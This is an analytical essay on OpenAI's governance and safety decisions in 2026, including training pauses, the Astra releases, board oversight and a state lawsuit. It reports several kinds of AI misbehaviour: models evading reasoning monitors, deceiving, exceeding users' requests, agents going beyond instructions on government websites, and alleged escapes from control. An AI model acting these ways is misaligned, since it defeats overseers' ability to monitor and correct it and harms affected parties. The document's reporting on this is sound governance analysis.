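OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after it had ended. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Engineers used the time to secure OpenAI's research computers and to monitor the models more closely. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development because of safety concerns.

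The company's stated reasons included the break-in and early signs that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might have "critical" hacking abilities. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. The break-in probably explains when OpenAI stopped, and the misalignment helps explain why the largest run stayed on hold after other training had resumed.

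Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly explained the pause and described it as the company's choice. Four days earlier Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, and it carried on while OpenAI stopped some of its work.

The pause was costly. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computing as running it. The company was also under commercial pressure: Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. Some online commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily rule that out, but OpenAI had good reasons not to tell investors that it was slowing down.

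Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The training pause alone may therefore not have delayed any upcoming launch. The delay to Astra was a separate decision.

### The rule that slowed Astra

On 6 August, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is critical in this area if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until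 the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

The framework requires safeguards for a critical model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. This written rule therefore helped to slow Astra, and the board would deserve some credit if it was responsible for the rule. It is unclear whether the SSC approved the 2025 version that applied to Astra. Even if it did, managers might have adopted the same rule anyway.

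The rule also left the hardest decision to management. Managers knew they had to slow down, but no published standard specified when they could stop waiting. OpenAI had written that it would update the framework before any model became critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need".

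### Four weeks at most

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. On 3 September it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

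OpenAI said it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" but did not give the original release date. If Astra had been ready to launch on 7 August, the delay was 27 days. If OpenAI had always planned to launch it in early September, the extra work may not have delayed it at all. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release, so there was probably a delay of less than a month.

Some safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credited much of the improvement in Astra's behaviour to long-running research, so we cannot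 attribute all of it to a few weeks in August.

OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and this became harder with Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, the company said Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to hide from the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it broke safety restrictions less often overall.

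That was a difficult trade-off, because a better-behaved model is safer, but staff are less likely to notice if it does misbehave. Directors with a duty only to the mission might reasonably want to make that decision. OpenAI did not mention the SSC in any of the four posts it published about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. The restructuring agreements promised the committee an effective right to approve safety decisions, and OpenAI's first critical model should have been an obvious case for using that right. The committee may well have approved the release, but the posts give no sign that it made the company wait.

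### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he said being in a race was no reason for rash decisions.

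OpenAI kept the promise within three days. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites that summer. In one case, they had found already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours later OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future.

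On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had exceeded users' requests without checking with them. It also said OpenAI would not release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) described a delay.

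The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of a changed launch than the delay to Astra is. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in a particular month and called it off because staff had found that the model was deceptive. A shortage of computing capacity might have made the decision easier, since OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity, but it would not explain the deception.

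The Associated Press credited the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and did not mention the SSC. The committee might still have played a part, for example by setting the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or by asking a question that led the researchers to investigate further. The public learned of its part in earlier delays only when Kolter testified. For now, though, the evidence better supports crediting the researchers and their managers.

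By December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about nine weeks after the start of October for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the SSC set conditions for that release.

### Pressure from staff and politicians

Managers were also responding to their employees. After the break-in, 394 employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for AI companies to develop their most powerful models more slowly. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, with coining the term "pacing". OpenAI used the word in the title of its August post.

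Employees probably influenced the slowdown more than any director did, though no manager has said that the petition was decisive. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, but this time staff pressure favoured caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The company was already losing safety leaders, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended its shorter tests in 2025.

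Just over a week before OpenAI announced its first pause, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down, TechSpot reported. President Trump, however, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI was also facing public criticism over the break-in and its other incidents, which gave it a reason to be seen acting. It stopped training in September within hours of disclosing what its agents had done, which suggests that outside pressure affected that pause in particular.

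Helen Toner welcomed the August pause. She said pacing meant giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, whether voluntarily or under compulsion, rather than a delay of fixed length. OpenAI seems to have acted voluntarily in 2026, which leaves open what would happen if its managers and directors disagreed about how much time was enough.

### What the SSC oversaw

OpenAI gave the SSC a role after the break-in. In its first post about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" and "regularly briefing" the committee on those controls and their effects. On 24 July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was investigating "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July, the company said it would take the finished review to the committee and to the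 Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

The wording suggests that managers acted first and told the directors afterwards. If the SSC had ordered the controls, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to say so, since it was trying to reassure the public that someone was in charge. The committee may have pressed for tougher measures in private, but OpenAI did not describe any conditions the directors had set.

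The directors also had less clear authority over training than over releases, and because they worked part-time, they could hardly manage this kind of danger from day to day. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. A committee could approve such a rule or check that staff followed it, but it could not meet quickly enough to apply it.

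What the SSC knew before the break-in is less clear. Staff had noticed warning signs as early as May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI halted its cyber tests after an internal server crashed on 4 July, then resumed them three days later. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about these problems. The directors either knew and let the tests continue, missing a chance to prevent the attack, or were uninformed, much like the outside directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

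The people best placed to keep the directors informed were leaving. Heidecke announced his departure days before the attack, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the SAG, also left. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Other employees could run the same tests just as well, but the directors would have to learn whom to ask.

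### A new director who expects serious danger

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board and the SSC. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He would not sit on the company's board, so he would not have to weigh investors' interests.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that people might soon lose control of AI permanently and catastrophically. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but stressed that these were personal beliefs and did not come from a precise model. His numbers imply that if nothing goes wrong in the first year, the risk rises to an average of about 6 percent in each of the next two.

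He was most worried about AI that can do AI research by itself. Each generation could help build a better one, and progress might become too fast for people to keep the systems under control. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He listed slowing development among the steps a company could take. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

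Christiano joined the board after the first pause and the delay to Astra, so he cannot have caused either. He had been a director for about two and a half weeks when OpenAI paused training again and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. That timing is weak evidence of his influence, because a new director would have had little time to change anything and researchers could have found the model's faults without him.

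He also asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a committee that asks for delays in private earns little trust, even if the delays are real. Christiano has more expertise in AI safety than most company directors, but the public will see little benefit from it unless the SSC says more about its work.

### The dismissed researchers

In the week that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it fired the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was helping to investigate the break-in. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported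 in October.

The researchers wrote to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council the following week. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak said he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had discussed his work with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes and asked the IT department again to remove her access.

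Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what information the three shared or with whom. A company must be able to protect its secrets, especially those that would help someone steal or copy a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that California's whistleblower protections generally cover reports to the government or within the company, but not reports to private outside groups. The dismissals may therefore have been lawful, even if unwise.

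The SSC depends on employees to tell it when something is wrong. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the committee could miss warnings without knowing it, whatever its formal powers. The researchers asked OpenAI to honour Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside experts, and no further developments that would make models harder to monitor.

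The last request concerns the committee's main purpose. OpenAI had released Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Korbak had worked on finding out why. If the directors agree with him, they could refuse to approve a future model that is even harder to monitor, which would be a much clearer act of restraint than overseeing an investigation.

### The first year under the agreements

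Two groups campaigning for stronger oversight reviewed OpenAI's first year under the restructuring agreements, and neither was satisfied. Their campaigning is a reason to treat their judgements with some caution, but many of the facts they cite are easy to check.

Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI with slowing Astra and the SSC with the delays that Kolter had described in court. Its larger concern was how little the public knew. It also noted that the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

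The group also found that although California can penalise OpenAI for breaking its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that policy leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. The commitment appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can revise. The rule that slowed Astra in August is therefore mostly voluntary, and the SSC may be the only body that could make managers follow it.

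The other review, *OpenAI Report Card*, found that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The reviewers thought the appointment looked like public relations. It may have been, but if OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it could have chosen someone less likely to object to its plans.

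Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on the company's board too. They included David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The reviewers also pointed to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own shares. D'Angelo has been on the Safety and Security Committee since 2024. Chipmakers do well when AI companies train and run more models, so he could gain from faster growth, although the agreements forbid him to consider that in safety decisions.

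The agreements also require OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI had not yet published the first one in September, and Not For Private Gain expected it soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October. The group wanted OpenAI to explain when the SSC had delayed models, what the committee had known before the break-in, and what staff and money it had. It also asked whether OpenAI still stood by the Charter's stop-and-assist promise. Answers to the first two questions could settle much of the uncertainty about 2026, but OpenAI could meet the reporting requirement without describing any particular delay.

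### California's lawsuit

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had tested models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", though it knew the models were dangerous. It also alleged that OpenAI had broken its own policies, put growth ahead of safety, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

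Bonta also alleged that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the SSC had many chances to ask for changes, provided someone told it about the incidents. In his introduction, Bonta calls the two defendants "OpenAI" and does not separate the directors' actions from the company's. That makes sense for a complaint about the harm as a whole. But to show that the nonprofit failed at oversight, rather than just owned a company that failed, he would need evidence of what its directors knew.

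In its defence, OpenAI can point out that it stopped some work at once, paused training, brought in outside investigators and warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. These steps help to show that it took the problem seriously afterwards, but they are a weaker answer to the charge that it should have acted in May or June.

The complaint also raises doubts about the state's ability to supervise the nonprofit. Bonta's office can meet OpenAI's senior staff every quarter, but he evidently did not learn what he wanted to know from those meetings. He accused the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

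One of the warnings in the complaint is almost certainly Christiano's. Bonta quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", in a passage that matches Christiano's statement word for word. Christiano is a member of the SSC, so the state is using a statement by someone who helps to direct the charity to argue against it.

Bonta sued under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, and asked for both an injunction and penalties. The injunction could matter more to the pace of development, because it might require safer testing before any release, the stage at which the SSC's power is least clear. Penalties against the Foundation would be an odd remedy on their own, because they would take money from a charity whose assets Bonta is supposed to protect.

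### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that the company planned to do so in 2027 or sooner. Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look closely at Altman's business dealings before any listing, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

The nonprofit could keep control of OpenAI after a listing, because its control comes from its Class N shares rather than the size of its stake. The SSC's powers come from separate agreements. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both would survive a listing. This is a sensible request, because a new share structure would give the company a natural opportunity to change them.

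However, selling new shares would make it somewhat easier for other shareholders to remove a company director against the Foundation's wishes, though it would still be difficult. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26 to 20 percent, removal would require the support of about five-sixths of the other shares instead of nine-tenths, assuming that each share carries one vote.

Day-to-day pressure might change more if OpenAI went public. In 2026 it could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without an immediate fall in its share price, because its shares were not publicly traded. Directors of a listed company would see the cost of a delay in the share price at once, and many employees would see it in the value of their own shares. SSC members must ignore that cost when they make safety decisions, but the rule doesn't cover the managers who decide what to bring to them, unless those managers are also directors.

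Going public could also make restraint easier to see. A public company generally has to tell investors about events that significantly affect its business, and a long delay to a flagship model could be one. Investors would want to know who ordered the delay and how long it would last. The SSC might then have to explain its decisions more often than it did when the company was private, though mostly to investors who would prefer an earlier release.

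## Competing explanations of the board's record

OpenAI's directors could legally have stopped any release, but the public knows of only two formal requests for delay from them in eleven years, plus an uncounted number of informal ones. Some people think that money outweighed the mission, others think that competition would have hurried any developer, and others blame the way OpenAI set up its board. The directors may also have usually agreed with the releases and so had little reason to delay them. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the best one may differ between 2022 and 2026.

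### Profit and the people paid in shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives the fullest version of the profit explanation. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who asked why companies give up their social aims over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a public company and raise its profits by making it "dirty". A small shareholder may prefer a clean company, but he sells because he knows his few shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore make the company dirty themselves before a bidder can.

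OpenAI had no scattered shareholders who could sell it in this way. When a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control in February 2025, Altman turned it down. The chapter instead locates the danger in "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and can also cripple the company by leaving.

Startups create superstakeholders by paying top researchers in shares, because they cannot pay them enough in cash and banks rarely lend to startups. An engineer who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a cautious employer, since she could lose her job if a gamble fails and earns nothing extra if it succeeds. If she owns shares, she profits when the gamble succeeds. An AI researcher also has less to fear from failure than most employees, because other companies are eager to hire her.

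Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in one sale of employees' shares and at $80 billion in the next, about a year later, so the same holding was worth roughly 2.8 times as much. The profit cap did little to weaken the financial incentive. If Microsoft's cap had been as high as the first investors' 100 times, its $13 billion could have earned $1.3 trillion before reaching the cap. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers, and Altman once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them.

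If this explanation is right, directors should meet fierce resistance when a decision threatens the value of the shares. They did in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. But the chapter acknowledges that its account of the staff's motives is speculation, and the letter they signed was mostly about the directors' competence.

Profit explains much less of what happened before the firing. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, as Fan and Nguyen note. They are not known to have objected to launching ChatGPT or GPT-4, so nobody had to overpower them to do it. Profit also doesn't explain the events of 2026 well. OpenAI was worth far more than in 2023, yet hundreds of its employees signed a petition for slower development, and managers paused training. Caution may have become profitable, since a disaster would also destroy the value of the shares.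 But if owning shares can make people either hasty or careful, we can predict little about what they will do from the fact that they own some.

*Amoral Drift* considers ways to pay staff without creating this pressure. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years, but someone would have to measure safety, and a danger that took ten years to appear would not affect anyone's pay. A company could also fund salaries by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its social aims, but buyers would be hard to find.

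### Would a charity have raced too?

The competition explanation holds even if nobody wants money. Suppose a charity with no investors has a model ready. Releasing it now would cause 10 units of harm. Spending a month repairing a safeguard would reduce that to 6, but during that month some users would switch permanently to a careless rival, whose model would cause 20 units of harm if everyone used it.

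If 20 percent of users switch, the total harm is 8.8 units, and the charity should wait. If 40 percent switch, the total is 11.6, and a board that cares only about reducing harm should release the model at once. Waiting and releasing at once cause equal harm when about 29 percent switch.

The result depends heavily on how much harm the rival's model would do. If it would also do only 6 units, waiting is better no matter how many users leave. Directors who accept the argument for racing therefore need good information about other companies' safeguards, and much of what they hear will come from managers who want to launch.

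The example also assumes that the rival's speed is fixed, but OpenAI's releases affected how fast its rivals moved. ChatGPT set off a race, and the forecasters OpenAI consulted about GPT-4 predicted that releasing it later would reduce the race's acceleration. A leader may slow everyone a little by waiting, but a company in third place probably can't. So the argument for racing was weakest in 2022 and early 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, and stronger by the "code red" of December 2025, when Google had overtaken it on many tests.

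William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI over its approach to safety, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that the incentives for rapid deployment "apply to the entire industry", according to TechTarget. If he is right, companies with different owners should release models at similar speeds, and none should hold back alone for long.

The second prediction has not held up well. OpenAI paused training in 2026 while Anthropic carried on. Anthropic had restricted access to a powerful model called Mythos, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares that step to OpenAI's limited first release of Astra. Competition evidently leaves a company some room to be careful, although both companies kept selling their other models.

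### Did OpenAI release models more slowly than its rivals?

Launch dates offer a rough check on the first prediction. The table counts each newly named or numbered model that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic presented as one of its leading general models. It leaves out small versions, specialised models, updates that kept an old name, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was not a frontier model. Previews count from the day the company announced them. The count stops at the end of 2025 because an average that included 2026 would hide that year's training pauses and restricted releases.

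| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (6 November) | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 December) | Claude (14 March), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 November) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September) | Gemini 1.5 (15 February), Gemini 2.0 (11 December) | Claude 3 (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Gemini 2.5 (25 March), Gemini 3 (18 November) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
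| Average interval | 125 days | 185 days | 110 days |
| Median interval | 118 days | 210 days | 104 days |
| Shortest and longest | 29 and 237 days | 71 and 300 days | 55 and 249 days |

OpenAI, the company under nonprofit control, released models a little less often than Anthropic and considerably more often than Google. It launched two of these models in 2024 and five in 2025, the first full year in which the SSC could order a delay. Anthropic's count also rose from two to five, which suggests a common cause.

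Counting only whole new generations gives a different answer, and OpenAI then looks by far the slowest. It took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while Google averaged 357 days between Gemini generations and Anthropic averaged 267 days between Claude generations. But the gap mostly reflects how OpenAI named its models, since o1 and o3 changed what its customers could do more than many new version numbers have.

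Even the better count can't show whether the committee delayed anything. Suppose the committee had caused six delays of two weeks each after September 2024, and each had pushed back every later release. OpenAI's five intervals from o1-preview to GPT-5.2 averaged 91 days. Without the delays, they would have averaged 74. But the intervals range from 29 to 168 days, so nobody could detect a 17-day difference in the average.

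Three companies are also too few to show the effect of ownership, and their models differ in size and purpose. Google, for instance, first released Gemini 2.0 as a small, fast version. Google also has a large search business to protect, which may have made it careful for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic also has an unusual structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and *Amoral Drift* describes a trust that was set up to keep the company to its mission and was due to gain the right to choose three of the company's five directors by 2025. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. Only the company and some long-standing shareholders can sue them, and shareholders are unlikely to complain that trustees allowed a profitable risk. Google is the only one of the three companies without a special body to guard a mission, and it released the fewest models.

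OpenAI may have slowed relative to its rivals in 2026. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said the company had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its competitors. Management had already paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face, so a slower year would not be evidence of restraint by the board. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about three months, a shorter gap than OpenAI's earlier average.

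### Why OpenAI's case cannot separate profit from competition

Pressure from investors and competition from rivals grew together at OpenAI, so either could explain the change in its behaviour. When it held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had little to sell and few competitors. By the time it launched GPT-4, it had billions of dollars from Microsoft and was racing other developers. To separate the two causes, it would help to compare a developer that had investors but no rivals with one in the reverse position, but OpenAI has mostly been neither.

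OpenAI's early sales of GPT-3 come closest to separating the effect of investors from that of competition. From June 2020 it had a major investor and paying customers, but for most of the next 17 months few companies sold anything comparable, and it kept a waiting list throughout. This suggests that competition hurried OpenAI more than investors did. The evidence is weak, though, because the sums were much smaller then and OpenAI may have kept the list because it was short of computers.

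Competition also produces pressure for profit. OpenAI says it needs private capital, and must offer investors a return, to compete with Google, Amazon and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* calls this persuasive as "textbook economics", but points out that the firms rich enough to finance AI are the ones that already dominate technology. A charity that refused their money might be unable to keep competing, but taking it would give the charity a profit motive.

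In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies were under "enormous pressure" both to launch before their rivals and to attract investors' money, but she did not separate the two pressures either. She had observed them for more than two years as a member of OpenAI's board.

### Rules for every company

If both pressures come from outside the boardroom, a better board may not be enough to resist them. Toner and Tasha McCauley drew that conclusion in The Economist in May 2024. Business Insider reported that they stood by their decision to fire Altman, but argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. A law that binds every developer addresses the competition argument, because a company that waits for a required test does not lose customers to a rival that skips it.

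Toner gave her reasons in more detail at the Senate hearing, the day after OpenAI announced that the reformed SSC could delay releases. She wrote that there was no agreed method for measuring how dangerous a model was, so even a well-meaning company did not know how much testing was enough. At some companies, she wrote, staff therefore did whatever safety work they could "cram" in before the launch date. She said she had learned on the board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

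She proposed requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and serious incidents, having licensed outside auditors check some systems, and giving legal protection to employees who raise concerns. She also wanted clearer rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

Toner's argument about measurement could also be used against her proposals, because if the companies can't tell how dangerous a model is, a regulator will find it at least as hard. AI companies give much the same reason for saying it is too early to regulate. Toner replied that they keep building stronger systems without waiting for the science. Her proposals also mostly avoid the difficulty, because officials can demand to see test results before they know exactly which results should stop a launch. Disclosure alone would have helped OpenAI's directors, because an outside auditor could have told them whether GPT-4's features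 had passed review, and they would not have had to rely on Altman.

*Amoral Drift* similarly concludes that any reform of a company's governance depends on finding investors and employees who accept it, and that those who do not can go to a less careful competitor.

### The legal risk of slowing down together

Without a law, the companies might agree to slow down, but that carries its own legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

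The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down for the sake of safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Amodei had seen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some conversations about safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

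The plaintiffs also cite a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of taking a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

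The lawsuit's claims are unproven, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show that four public expressions of support amount to an agreement. But the legal risk alone could make lawyers nervous about talks between rivals. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, a delay that OpenAI's board orders on its own is clearly legal, but a joint delay, in which each company would lose fewer customers, may not be. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a careful rival could raise the same problem, since keeping it would involve an agreement between two competitors.

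### Could a better-built board have done more?

The design explanation is more hopeful, because the flaws it identifies are ones that OpenAI could fix. Besides the board's weak tools for checking Altman, Fan and Nguyen point to its constant turnover and its members' conflicts of interest. Holden Karnofsky resigned in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman left in March 2023 over his investments in other AI businesses, Shivon Zilis went the same month, and Will Hurd followed in July. Adam D'Angelo stayed, though he was developing a chatbot platform called Poe. (He has described Poe as more of a partner to ChatGPT than a competitor.)

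One proposal would have state law require every AI startup to have an AI safety committee on its board. The committee would have three independent members, all experts in AI safety, who would arrange regular audits and could consult outside specialists. It is modeled on the audit committee of a listed company, which checks the accounts and handles whistleblower complaints. OpenAI's SSC only partly fits this proposal, since Zico Kolter was its only AI researcher for its first two years as an independent committee.

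If board design matters, a better-designed board should restrain deployment more, and OpenAI's did. In 2022 the outside directors did not know that ChatGPT was coming. By 2026 a committee with an expert chair had examined models before launch and obtained delays, without resistance from managers. OpenAI still had investors and rivals, so this is the strongest evidence against the view that profit or competition makes any restraint impossible. It isn't conclusive, because the models had also become more dangerous and two attorneys general were monitoring the company.

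People who favour redesign disagree about what to change. An article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI's experience was a reason to keep overseers but protect them better from the profit motive and the company's hierarchy. *Amoral Drift*, by contrast, suggests that the board of 2023 may have been too isolated. It had no shareholders to answer to and was removed from daily work, so it may not have foreseen how employees and Microsoft would react to the firing. Sutskever's testimony that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly supports this explanation.

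Both could be right. Directors can be free of pressure from employees and still talk to them often. Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, supports this. *Amoral Drift* cites findings that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission, and that these companies do well when the directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's two boards share most of their members, so they offer little separation.

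Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School doubt that stronger guardians are the answer. In a paper discussed in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), they object that OpenAI and Anthropic take investors' money and then let people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. They found only one earlier example, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. The guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission, according to the abstract on LexBlog.

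One ice cream company is weak evidence about AI, but OpenAI's own history gives the warning some support. When OpenAI's directors used their greatest power in 2023, they nearly drove the researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say over them. A smaller power, such as refusing to approve a launch until a test is finished, would be much less likely to backfire.

### If the directors agreed with the releases

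For much of its history, the old board had the votes to adopt a rule requiring its approval for every major launch. It is not known to have tried, which suggests that most directors did not think releases were the problem.

OpenAI has a serious case for releasing models often. In its 2025 post on iterative deployment, it argued that releasing each system helps it understand misuse, gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. Laboratory tests can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of finding it. A product that handles a million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily, and the company could start fixing the fault.

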